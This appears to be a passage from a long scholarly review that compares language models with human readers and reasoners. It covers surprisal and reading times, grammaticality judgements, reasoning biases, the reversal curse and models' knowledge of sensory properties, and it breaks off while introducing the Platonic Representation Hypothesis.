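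In *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times*, Oh and Schuler (2023) used the Pythia models to separate the effects of size and training, since Pythia's developers had saved copies of each model during training. The eight models they tested ranged from 70 million to 12 billion weights and were trained on the same text in the same order. Most fitted reading times best after 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, when size made no systematic difference. By the end of training, after about 300 billion tokens, fit worsened with each increase in size. They also trained some much smaller models, and the smallest of these never fitted as well, apparently because they could not learn enough. Fit to reading times therefore improves with next-word prediction up to a point and then declines, which explains why the older and newer studies disagreed.

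The figure of 2 billion tokens is rough. The nearest saved copies of the model were from steps 512 and 2,000, so the true peak could be anywhere between about 1 and 4 billion tokens, and including word frequency in the regression might move it. The best-fitting model is closer to a person in the amount of its training than a modern commercial model is, but 2 billion tokens is still about 16 times as much language as a child has heard by the age of 12.

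Natural Stories also has a problem. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the corpus's original release paired each reading time with the wrong word, one position away. The maintainers announced the error in May 2025, after more than a hundred papers had cited the corpus. The reversal does not depend on Natural Stories alone, because the eye-tracking data show the same pattern. But researchers had taken the misaligned data as support for a theory about the difficulty of the current word. They may have missed the error because in self-paced reading a hard word often delays the key presses after it too.

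Larger models match people's cloze guesses better but their reading times worse. Jacobs and Grobol suggest that guessing draws more on meaning and the wider context, while reading depends more on familiar local sequences of words. If so, a model could match people's deliberate guesses without matching the expectations that affect their reading, and researchers who describe a model's prediction as "human-like" would need to specify which of the two they mean.

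### Superhuman memory

Oh and Linzen attribute the reversal to memory. A large model retains more of its training text than people retain of what they read, and it has almost perfect access to the earlier words of the current passage. Both make some words much easier for a model to predict than for a human reader.

For long-term memory, their example is "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo". A model that has stored this fact gives "Tupelo" a high probability. Many readers have never learned it or have forgotten it, so they can expect a city but not Tupelo specifically. People's expectations also seem to spread over words with related meanings, which can make even an incorrect city easier to read. Training rewards a model only for predicting the actual next word, which pushes it to put most of its probability on a single city.

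The results for names fit this account but could have another explanation. Oh and Schuler cite experiments in which people took longer to process names than ordinary nouns, apparently because a name calls up more associations. "Presley" could therefore be slow to read even for someone who expected it. More direct evidence comes from a 2026 study by Iza Škrjanec and Vera Demberg. Some extra training on specialised text, such as biology and physics textbooks, helped models predict the reading times of people who knew the subject, but too much made the predictions worse. Oh and Linzen call the existing evidence preliminary and propose asking readers which facts they know, then timing them as they read sentences that contain those facts.

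The effect of short-term memory is clearest when a passage repeats. A standard language model predicts each token from stored information about every earlier token in its context, and this information does not fade. When a long passage appears a second time, the model can copy it and give each word a probability close to 1. People predict the repeated words less accurately, and they speed up less on a second reading than they would if they remembered the text word for word.

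The same difference may explain why models cope better with nested clauses. "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt" is grammatical and means that the dog chased the cat, the cat loved the rat, and the rat ate the malt. When readers reach "ate", they have seen three nouns that could be its subject, and they often lose track of which one is. They slow down at the main verb of such sentences by more than a model's surprisal predicts. Similarly, people sometimes accept "The keys on the table is rusty" because they connect the verb with the nearby "table" instead of "keys". Models make this mistake much less often, perhaps because candidate subjects interfere with each other less in a model's memory.

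In a garden-path sentence, the reader's first analysis turns out to be wrong. "The old man the boat" seems to be about an old man until the second "the", where the reader has to reinterpret "man" as a verb meaning "to crew". To predict how much such a sentence slows people down, researchers first use ordinary sentences to estimate how reading time varies with surprisal, as *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) describes. They then apply that estimate to the difference in surprisal between the ambiguous sentence and an unambiguous version. For example, if each extra bit added 5 ms, a difference of 4 bits would predict a 20 ms delay. People's actual delays are far longer than language models' surprisals predict.

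Oh and Linzen suggest that a model has enough memory to keep several analyses of a sentence open, so its surprisal rises less when one of them fails. But readers who have to discard one analysis and build another may also need extra time that doesn't depend on how probable the words are. If so, even a model with human-like memory would underestimate the delay, and surprisal theory would be incomplete even if researchers could measure readers' own probabilities. Garden-path sentences are a hard test for the theory because researchers estimate the slope from other sentences, so they can't adjust it to mask the error.

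### Experiments that weaken a model's memory

If superhuman memory causes the mismatch, limiting a model's memory should reduce it, and several experiments have found that it does. In 2022 Tatsuki Kuribayashi and colleagues gave models only the last few words of the context, and the models' surprisals fitted English and Japanese reading times better. Two later teams got a similar improvement by making models give more weight to recent words. In sentences with nested clauses, Michael Hahn and colleagues reduced the influence of very common words, which people are less likely to remember, and this brought the predictions for the main verb closer to human reading times.

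In a 2025 paper, Thamma and Heilbron reported that a human-like fleeting memory helped their models learn language but made them worse at predicting reading times. This is hard to reconcile with the simple version of the memory account, in which any realistic forgetting should improve those predictions. Oh and Linzen acknowledge the result only briefly, though they say that existing methods of simulating forgetting are crude. Most make words fade according to their age or frequency, while people may forget whole phrases together or confuse similar items.

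A better fit after weakening memory is not decisive either, because changes that have nothing to do with forgetting can also improve the fit. One is to raise the temperature, the setting that flattens a model's probabilities. At temperature τ, a word's surprisal becomes

surprisal(w) / τ + log₂ Σ p(x)^(1/τ)

The first term only changes the scale, which the regression would correct. The second adds an amount that depends on the context, and at temperatures above 1 it is largest where the model has spread its probability over many words. Tong Liu and colleagues found in 2024 that this adjustment improved the fit to reading times, and asked in their title whether it did so for the "right reasons". The adjustment doesn't change the model's memory. The model may have been too confident, which superhuman memory could cause, but so could other things.

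### Different computations behind similar surprisals

Buxó-Lugo and colleagues object to choosing models by how well they fit reading data. They compared three models of similar size: GPT-2, a Pythia model, and RoBERTa, which learns to fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. GPT-2's and Pythia's final probabilities had a correlation of 0.92, and all three models' probabilities were related to people's cloze answers. To see how the models arrived at these probabilities, the team used the logit lens, which converts each layer's activity into the predictions the model would make if that layer were the last. People's answers became more probable gradually in Pythia, but in GPT-2 and RoBERTa much of the change came at the final layer.

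The team also counted how many of the top ten guesses at each layer were real words. In Pythia's early layers hardly any were, and the guesses for a sentence about Easter Island included strings of brackets and punctuation. GPT-2's guesses were mostly words in almost every layer. RoBERTa's guesses were words in the first layers, but not in the middle layers, and were words again by the end.

Some of this contrast may come from the logit lens itself, which converts early layers into words using the numbers a model uses to convert its last layer. GPT-2 and RoBERTa also use these numbers to take words in, so their early layers are bound to look more like words. Pythia has separate numbers for input and output, which Buxó-Lugo and colleagues give as the probable reason for its early results. But GPT-2 and RoBERTa still differ despite sharing this design, so the researchers' general point holds.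 Two models can assign very similar probabilities to words but compute them by different steps.

Buxó-Lugo and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that surprisals from language models explain little about how people read. They criticise surprisal theory for not depending on how a reader represents a sentence, which some researchers count as an advantage. In their view, a theory at Marr's computational level should at least state what the system computes and why. They also criticise Oh and Linzen for proposing to adjust models until they match people, when the failure of models that predict words well could mean that surprisal is useful only up to a point.

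The criticism is fair when researchers try dozens of models and keep the one with the highest score, but less fair to Oh and Linzen, whose proposals start from specific claims about what people forget. It is also a weak objection to the logarithmic effect. If the same curve appears with models that work differently inside, it probably reflects how predictable the words are rather than a peculiarity of one model, though it can't show what procedure readers use.

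Reading times measure only the time spent on a word already in view, a limit that better models would not remove. A long reading time might mean that the reader expected something else or that the word was hard to fit into the sentence, and often both are true of an unexpected word. The effect of entropy suggests that readers do some anticipating, but to detect a prediction before the word appears, researchers need a measurement from that moment, such as a recording of brain activity.

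## People and models given the same language and reasoning tests

Besides timing people as they read, psychologists ask them directly whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a conclusion follows. A language model can take the same test, but scores depend a great deal on how the tester asks the question, which complicates the comparison.

### Asking whether a sentence is grammatical

In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) tested three post-trained models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family on 80 English sentences covering eight points of grammar. Half of the sentences contained an error. Between November 2022 and February 2023, the models answered the question "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" ten times for each sentence. Eighty people answered the same question, each judging the ten sentences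 for one point of grammar ten times.

Guessing would score 50%, and the models did only slightly better. Their main fault was saying yes too often. Because half the sentences were correct, a model's accuracy and its share of yes answers are enough to work out how often it accepted each kind of sentence:

correct sentences accepted = yes answers + accuracy − 50%

incorrect sentences accepted = yes answers − accuracy + 50%

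| Model | Accuracy | Yes answers | Correct sentences accepted | Incorrect sentences accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci2 | 59.0% | 60.0% | 69.0% | 51.0% |
| davinci3 | 55.6% | 89.1% | 94.7% | 83.5% |
| ChatGPT | 57.0% | 75.0% | 82.0% | 68.0% |

People did about as well as the models on correct sentences and far better on incorrect ones. On average, nearly two of a model's ten answers to the same sentence differed from its usual one. Repetition made people more consistent but not the models. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned the rules of grammar and could not yet serve as models of the human capacity for language.

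### Comparing the probabilities of two sentences

A person can speak a language well without knowing what "grammatically correct" means. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, argue that the same is true of models, so asking a model whether a sentence is grammatically correct tests more than its grammar. For each of the 80 sentences, they wrote a second sentence that differed only in the point of grammar being tested, and checked which had the lower surprisal. Davinci2 and davinci3 had barely beaten chance when asked, but by this measure they were right almost every time on seven of the eight points of grammar.

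The exception was sentences with one clause nested inside another, some of them missing a verb, as in "The cake that the baker who the mayor had praised won a prize". People did badly on these too, getting 47.1% correct. The higher the models' surprisal for a sentence compared with its partner, the fewer people tended to accept it (correlations of −0.74 and −0.67).

Hu and colleagues also repeated the original test with the exact instructions given to people, who had to answer C for correct or N for not correct. The bias towards yes disappeared in every model except davinci2. Davinci2 and davinci3 still scored near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 beat people. GPT-3.5 Turbo is closely related to the ChatGPT model that had scored 57%, so the wording probably accounts for much of the difference between their scores.

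In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) object that people can judge a sentence on its own, a point also raised about the BabyLM tests. If surprisal reflected grammar, sentences above some level of surprisal should be ungrammatical. The best cutoff they found in the same data classified only 60% of sentences correctly for davinci2 and 58% for davinci3. They also found that the rescoring had counted "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as correct, though the model had only repeated a sentence and added the letter C.

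The failure of the cutoff has a simple explanation, which Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, set out mathematically. A sentence's probability depends on how likely anyone is to express its message, as well as on whether the writer made a mistake. Suppose a message m has probability P(m), writers make an error with a small probability ε, and there are K possible errors. Then, approximately,

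surprisal of the correct sentence = −log₂ P(m)

surprisal with one error = −log₂ P(m) + log₂(K/ε)

If writers make an error once in 100 sentences and there are ten possible errors, a particular error adds about 10 bits to a sentence's surprisal (its negative log probability). Those 10 bits are the whole difference between two sentences that share a message and differ only in the error. If the sentences are unrelated, a message that is a million times rarer adds 20 bits and hides the effect of grammar. For example, GPT-2 assigns a lower probability to the correct "The moons emerge" than to the incorrect "The moon emerge", because people seldom write about several moons.

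Tests on 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese mostly supported this. In English, GPT-2 and a Llama model with 70 billion weights preferred the correct sentence in about 80% of pairs. When the researchers pooled all the sentences, a randomly chosen correct one outranked a randomly chosen incorrect one at most 75% of the time, even after corrections for length and word frequency. Even close pairs differ a little in meaning, so *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) included pairs in which both sentences are grammatical but one ends in a rarer adjective and noun.

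A model may therefore have learned grammar even if a surprisal cutoff separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly. But people do judge single sentences, and surprisal can't explain how. The information needed for those judgments might lie elsewhere in the network. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) took 50,000 ordinary English sentences and damaged a copy of each by adding, deleting or shuffling words. They then trained a simple classifier to use a base model's internal activity to tell the two kinds apart. On sentences that people had judged, the classifier separated good from bad better than probability did. It also worked in other languages. With one model, it chose the correct sentence in 75% of Chinese pairs, compared with 62% for probability. It did worse than probability at telling plausible sentences from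 implausible ones, so it was picking up something closer to grammar than to likelihood. This shows that the network contains information about grammaticality, though the model may not use it to predict the next word.

### How newer models judge grammar

Models have since become much better at judging whether sentences are grammatical. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2024), in *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, tested GPT-4 in September 2023 on four of their original eight points of grammar, using the original question. It scored 80%, compared with 76% for people. It accepted 93.5% of the correct sentences but, given its overall score, rejected only about two thirds of the incorrect ones. It also changed its answers slightly more often than people did. The sentences had been public for months before the test, so GPT-4 may have seen them in training.

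In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) asked several 2026 models to choose the better sentence in 348 pairs from BLiMP, the grammar test used in the BabyLM Challenge. About 20 people had judged each pair. In 19 disputed pairs, no more than half of them had chosen the sentence that BLiMP counts as correct. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the majority of other people, and in how many of the disputed pairs it rejected BLiMP's answer.

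| Judge | Agreement with the majority | Disputed pairs caught |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 86.9% | 47% |
| Five people voting | 93.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.3% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.0% | 20% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 93.7% | 17% |

The models agree with the majority more often than five people do. But a program that always gave the official answer would agree about 95% of the time and identify none of the disputed pairs. For instance, people split evenly between "James is pleasant to flee from" and "James is apt to flee from", while all three models chose the first, which is the official answer. The models appear to have learned linguists' rules better than they have learned the variation among speakers, although 19 pairs are too few for a precise estimate.

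The models' mistakes also resemble one another's more than they resemble people's. When Gemini rated sentences one by one, it sometimes failed to prefer the sentence that most people had chosen. Ten smaller models, scored by probability, did 18.9 percentage points worse on those pairs than on the others. This figure covers the English pairs and a larger set in Quebec French, and a repeat in Dutch found a gap of 13.4 points. The English and French gap was bigger than the gap for pairs on which a single person had disagreed with the majority. An error shared by two models is therefore weak evidence that people would make it too.

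### Unequal instructions and practice

In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", the inner verb, "holds", goes with "man", and the outer verb, "are", goes with "keys". In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) tested four sizes of GPT-2 on such sentences by comparing the probabilities of the singular and plural verbs. Without "near the cabinet", the models almost always got the inner verb right. With such a phrase included, they did worse than chance when "man" came between two plural nouns. For example, after "The keys that the man near the cabinets", they tended to prefer the incorrect "hold". People in an earlier study also found the inner verb harder than the outer one, but stayed above chance.

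In 2023, however, Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024, *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*). When he put a few solved examples in the prompt, language models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced. People's advantage may itself have depended on practice, since *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) reports his finding that people start near chance on the hardest nested sentences, even after training.

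Solved examples could help a model by showing it which task to do or by teaching it a pattern it did not know. Practice could help people in the same ways, so a comparison of ability has to give people and models the same help. For a researcher who wants to model ordinary reading, a model's predictions without solved examples are still relevant, because people read newspaper sentences without seeing solved examples first.

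Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary task demands" for requirements of a test that are unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure. Having to answer a question about grammar is one such demand. Hu and Levy (2023) found in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* that models' answers became less consistent with the probabilities they assigned as the question moved further from next-word prediction. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) argues that these demands particularly hide the abilities of smaller models. This matters for any comparison with models trained on about as much language as a child encounters.

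It is not always clear which demands are auxiliary. In one kind of analogy puzzle, ABC becomes ABE, so MNO should become MNQ. Taylor Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that models matched or beat people on such puzzles. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then rearranged the alphabet, and the models' scores fell. Webb's team replied that the new version requires counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which models do badly without a program to help them. But people have to track positions too. If a model can draw an analogy only with a familiar alphabet, its ability is narrower than a person's, whatever the reason. The reply would be convincing if models that can count reliably did as well on the new puzzles as on the old ones.

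### Believable conclusions

An argument is logically valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. "All birds can fly, and penguins are birds, so penguins can fly" is valid, although its conclusion is false. "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers" is invalid, although its conclusion is true. People tend to judge such arguments partly by whether they believe the conclusion, a tendency psychologists call a content effect.

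The Wason selection task shows the same tendency. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The cards to turn over are A and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people choose the wrong cards, but they do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be an adult and the cards show two drinks and two ages.

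*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), by Lampinen and colleagues, tested people and models on this task, on arguments like the ones about penguins and roses, and on simple judgements about whether one statement follows from another. People and models both did better when the content supported the logical answer. The same change to a problem helped or hurt both, which is a closer match than similar overall scores would be.

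Some later models largely solve the selection task. In *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, Claude and Gemini were nearly perfect on a modified version in English, Hebrew and Russian. ChatGPT got 84.5% of answers right in English and 87.9% in Hebrew, but only 45.3% in Russian. The logic is the same in every language, so ChatGPT's success must depend partly on the wording. The text that models train on also contains many explanations of this famous puzzle.

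Models can also err by ignoring context. Someone who hears "If you mow the lawn, I'll pay you" normally assumes that there will be no pay otherwise, though this doesn't follow logically from the sentence. Someone who hears "If you're hungry, there are biscuits in the cupboard" assumes the biscuits are there either way. People interpret both kinds of sentence this way reliably, though not equally often. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared people and models on such sentences in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish, and argues that models rely too heavily on the literal form. People reason badly on logic tests because they bring in what they know about the world, but the same habit gives them the right answer on everyday conditionals, where models do worse.

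### Errors traced to next-token prediction

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023), by Tom McCoy and colleagues, argues that researchers can anticipate a model's strengths and weaknesses from the problem it was trained to solve. One expected weakness is that a model will do worse when the correct answer is unlikely text, even on a purely mechanical task such as applying the rot-13 cipher, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet.

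An invented case shows how this could happen. Suppose a model has to decode "gur png fng ba gur zht", which means "the cat sat on the mug". Its reading of the last word's letters favours "mug" over "mat" by 20 to 1, but its experience of English favours "mat" over "mug" by 100 to 1. If it combines the two in the standard way, by multiplying the odds, then

odds of "mug" to "mat" = 20 × 1/100 = 1/5

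The model gives the right answer only one time in six. If the last word had been "mat", the same decoding skill would have given odds of 2,000 to 1 in favour of the right answer.

People rely on expectations in a similar way when they read bad handwriting. With a pencil and a copy of the alphabet, though, they can decode a cipher letter by letter and write "mug" even if it seems odd. Models that write out intermediate steps can do something similar, which should weaken the effect. McCoy and colleagues find it remarkable that a system trained to predict text can use the cipher at all, and they do not mean their argument as a dismissal.

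A stranger failure is that models trained on a fact in one direction may not recall it in the other. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained models on invented facts, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), when a prompt gave these models the description and left them to supply the name, the right name was no more probable than a random one.

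Next-token prediction helps explain why a model can learn to give a description from a name but fail to give the name from the description. Training on a sentence that puts the name first raises the probability of the description after the name, but it doesn't train the model to produce the name after the description. A different training task can give a different result. On one reversal test, *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy for GLM, a model that learns by filling in gaps in text, and 0% for Llama, which predicts the next token. Further training with a new method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points.

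More text does not solve the problem, because most facts are rare and may appear in only one order. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping the words within each name in order. The models then did much better on reversed facts.

People have trouble with reversal too. Most can recite the alphabet much faster forwards than backwards. But someone who has learned who directed a film can usually answer whether the question starts from the film or the director. A fair comparison would give people the invented biographies in one order and test them in the other. They might make some errors, but a complete failure like the models' would be surprising. The models' failure also fits Byrnes's view of pretraining, since they acquired a tendency to produce one piece of text after another.

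### Centaur

Most of these studies test one ability at a time. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) instead tried to build a single model that predicts human behaviour across many psychology experiments. They further trained the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 on Psych-101, a collection of people's choices in such experiments.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that Centaur's ability to reproduce human behaviour does not show that it shares the mechanisms behind that behaviour. The paper grants that Centaur predicts the decisions of some participants in the test data well and does very well on the "cognitive decathlon", a set of tests its developers devised. Centaur's internal activity also seemed to become more like patterns in human behaviour during training. Binz and colleagues therefore consider it a candidate for a unified theory of cognition, a single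 account of how the mind works across tasks.

Predicting people's choices doesn't establish that a program makes them the same way people do. Suppose two players are each choosing between two slot machines. One keeps a running estimate of each machine's payouts, using the learning formula from the first section. The other stays with a machine that has just paid and leaves one that hasn't. While one machine keeps paying, both players stay with it, and a program could predict their choices without using either method. The players' choices differ when a machine with a long record of paying fails once, because the first player stays and the second leaves.

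Centaur could learn to predict both players, including the moment they diverge, if its training data contained enough such cases. That would make it useful for predicting what people will do in a new experiment. To explain people's choices, a psychologist would still have to find out whether Centaur keeps anything like a running estimate. Errors that Centaur shares with people are also less informative than those an ordinary language model shares with them, because Centaur's developers trained it directly on human choices, including mistakes.

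### Which shared errors suggest a shared cause

When people and models make the same mistake, finding out what makes it go away can help show whether it has the same cause in both. The content effect is the best candidate for a mistake with a common cause. People and models both have strong expectations about the world and seem to use them when the logic is hard to follow. Errors on improbable answers may also come from expectations, but about words rather than facts. This would be a similarity at Marr's computational level, because any system that has to decide on uncertain evidence benefits from considering what is likely.

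Models and people may make similar errors without using the same procedure. A model might have learned the content effect from people's faulty arguments in its training text, just as it might have learned structural priming from their sentences. Training a model on text without such arguments would help to distinguish copying from a shared procedure. If the effect remained, copying could not be its only cause.

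People and models probably make errors on nested clauses with a missing verb for different reasons. People's errors fit the memory limits described in the last section, which a standard model does not share. The model may have seen few correct examples of such sentences, or many in which the writer also left out a verb. If memory is the problem, readers should do better with the sentence on paper and unlimited time, but a model already has the whole sentence in its context.

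## What models trained on text know about colour, sound and touch

Most people learn what a lemon is by seeing, handling and tasting one as well as by hearing the word. A model trained only on text has only what people have written about them. That text is a sequence of discrete tokens, and nothing the model does during pretraining changes what comes next. Human senses deliver several continuous streams at once, and people partly control what they contain by moving. The eye sees fine detail only near the centre of gaze, so people shift their gaze several times a second. They also turn their heads to locate a sound and run their fingers over cloth to feel its texture.

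Speech also carries far less information than vision. Xie and Alanwar collected estimates of about 39 bits per second for speech and roughly 10 million for the signal from the retina to the brain, about 250,000 times as many. The retinal figure could be wrong by a factor of ten, but even then any description would leave out most of what its writer saw. A model trained on many descriptions may still be able to recover some of the missing information from patterns across them.

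### Comparing similarity judgements

Psychologists study perception partly by asking people how similar two colours, sounds or tastes are. The ratings for all the pairs form a table, and researchers can correlate them with a model's ratings of the same pairs. The ratings below are invented and run from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical).

| Pair | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 0.8 | 0.9 |
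| Red and green | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Red and blue | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Orange and green | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Orange and blue | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Green and blue | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Both columns average 0.4. If h is the human rating of a pair and m the model's, the correlation is

r = Σ(h − 0.4)(m − 0.4) / √[Σ(h − 0.4)² × Σ(m − 0.4)²] = 0.28 / 0.34 = 0.82

A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of ratings rise and fall exactly together. The calculation uses only the relations between colours, not how each colour looks.

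*Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) compared people with three OpenAI models, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models received descriptions instead of sights or sounds. A colour, for instance, was given as a hex code, such as #FF0000 for pure red. Each prompt gave three example pairs with human ratings and asked the model to rate another pair. The table shows the correlation the researchers highlight for each sense.

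| Sense | Stimuli | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones across two octaves | 0.92 |
| Loudness | 8 tones from 71.1 to 74.6 decibels | 0.89 |
| Colour | 14 colours | 0.89 |
| Speech sounds | 16 consonants | 0.57 |
| Taste | 10 flavours, including salt, sugar and quinine | 0.54 |
| Timbre | 12 musical instruments | 0.42 |

People generally hear tones as less alike the further apart they are, but similarity jumps at an octave, where one tone has twice the frequency of the other. The models' pitch ratings showed the same pattern. The models could not have memorised the human ratings for pitch or consonants, because the team had only just collected them. However, GPT-4 mentioned octaves and frequency ratios when justifying its ratings, so it may have been applying music theory it had read.

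The three highest correlations were for properties that are easy to express as numbers. A program could compare two hex codes by subtraction, without any information about how people see. Names such as "oboe" and "bassoon" can't be compared this way, and the correlation for timbre was much lower. But low correlations can also reflect disagreement among people. For consonants, the ratings of one half of the participants correlated at only 0.46 with those of the other half.

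*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021) found that representations of colour words learned only from text partly match the way people perceive colours. Language models did better than simple counts of which words occur together, but even the counts produced some match, so hex codes cannot be the whole explanation for colour. Harada, Aleixandre and colleagues (2026), in *Odor Maps from the LLM-derived similarity scores*, report that models can also use descriptive words to infer, to some degree, how similar smells are.

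Marjieh and colleagues also asked GPT-4 and people to name 330 colours in English and Russian. Russian has separate basic words for darker and lighter blue, *siniy* and *goluboy*. GPT-4 divided the blues roughly as Russian speakers do, even though the hex codes were the same in both languages. GPT-4 also overused some names, such as "turquoise", which was its most frequent answer for 46 colours, compared with 15 for English speakers.

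Even when a model's answers match human judgements, its internal representations may not match them at every layer. *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* (2026) compared successive layers of language models with human data on colour, pitch and taste. It reports that a human-like arrangement appears at some layers but does not last through to the output.

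### Sensory features of words

Similarity ratings cover a few carefully chosen stimuli, whereas *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) covers the meanings of about 4,400 English words. People had already rated these words on seven general qualities, such as how pleasant or exciting they are, and on how strongly they involve each of six senses and five parts of the body. The team asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini the same questions.

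An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), gives these correlations with people's average ratings:

| What the ratings measure | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| General qualities (median of seven) | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Senses and actions (median of eleven) | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Ease of imagining | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Experience by sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
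| Actions of the foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

In the published version, Xu and colleagues also test whether a model agrees with an individual person less than two people agree with each other. They found no evidence that the model agreed less in 16 of 28 comparisons for the general qualities. The same was true in 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for actions, and all six of these involved GPT-4. They suggest that people may seldom describe movements in words, or that concepts of action may depend more on having a body.

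GPT-4 and Gemini trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM trained only on text. GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 was greatest on the ratings most closely tied to sight, and the strength of that tie accounted for about 70% of the variation in its advantage. For Gemini's advantage over PaLM, the figure was about 26%. This suggests that images helped, but the models in each pair also differed in other ways that their developers have not disclosed. DeepSeek-V3, which takes only text, did about as well as GPT-4 in a later check, so images cannot be the only way to improve. Marjieh and colleagues found no special benefit for colour. GPT-4's correlation was 0.15 higher than the average of the other two models for colour, and 0.16 higher for pitch and taste.

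The rating task may also underestimate what models know. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) reports that people gave "lemon" 4.45 out of 5 for taste, while Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google, gave it 0.01. Gemma's training text probably included the fact that lemons are sour, so the model may have failed to turn that knowledge into a rating. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* reports that training a model further on some human sensory ratings can substantially improve its other ratings. This training might add knowledge about the senses or simply teach the model how to use the scale.

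Xu and colleagues asked the models how much "human beings" experience a word through the senses, because models asked about their own experience replied that they had no body. A high correlation with human ratings therefore shows that a model can give accurate information about what people experience, as a textbook can.

Models also differ from people when the task leaves open what to mention. In property-generation experiments, people list the properties of a concept, and they mention sensations, feelings and social situations even for abstract nouns. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two such experiments with 21 models and found a large and consistent difference from people. But it also found activity related to sensation and bodily states inside Google's Gemma models, so a model can have information about the senses without using it as people do.

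### What people learn without sight

People born blind can learn about colour only from language and inference, which makes them a natural comparison for text-only models. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* cites studies from 2018 and 2020 that found congenitally blind people had a striking grasp of which colours are similar and what colours objects have. These findings contradict philosophers since Locke and Hume who have doubted that such people could acquire coherent knowledge of colour.

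Blind people's knowledge of appearance differs in some ways from sighted people's. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* describes a study by Kim and colleagues in which blind and sighted people broadly agreed about the size, shape and texture of animals but disagreed in places. For instance, both groups judged elephants larger than cows, but only the sighted group judged bears larger than cows. In a study by Connolly and colleagues, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour to sort them into groups.

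According to Xie and Alanwar, colour is the feature of animals that blind people learn least well. A plausible reason is that colour is harder to infer than other features. Anyone who knows that a robin is a bird can work out that it has feathers and a beak, but not that its breast is red.

In *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, blind and sighted people judged the similarity of words. The two groups' judgements differed more for mammals and birds, such as crows and doves, than for places, such as swamps and bays. Blind people's brains still had a normal specialisation for living things, so a brain can develop similar organisation from different experience. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* also found the largest differences for animals. Blind people gestured less than sighted people when conveying animals, but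 equally often when conveying objects that people handle.

These results weaken the claim that a learner has to see to know much about how things look. They do not show what language can teach by itself, because blind people can also touch a banana, hear a crow and ask questions about both. A language model learns without any of these, though from far more text than any person could read. Blind people and language models are therefore most alike in what they don't know, since both do worst on details that people rarely mention and that can't be inferred from anything else.

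### Whether different models converge

If text preserves so much of the structure of the world, a model trained on text and one trained on photographs might come to organise it alike. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that they do. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they train on. (Plato thought that the things people see are shadows of a more fundamental reality.)

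To test this, researchers show photographs to a vision model and their captions to a language model. One measure then finds each item's k nearest neighbours in each model, meaning the k other items that produce the most similar internal activity. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common:

score = average of (shared neighbours / k)

If a photograph of a beagle and its caption share three of their ten nearest neighbours, the pair scores 0.3. With k neighbours and n pairs, two unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) on average, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours and 1,024 pairs.

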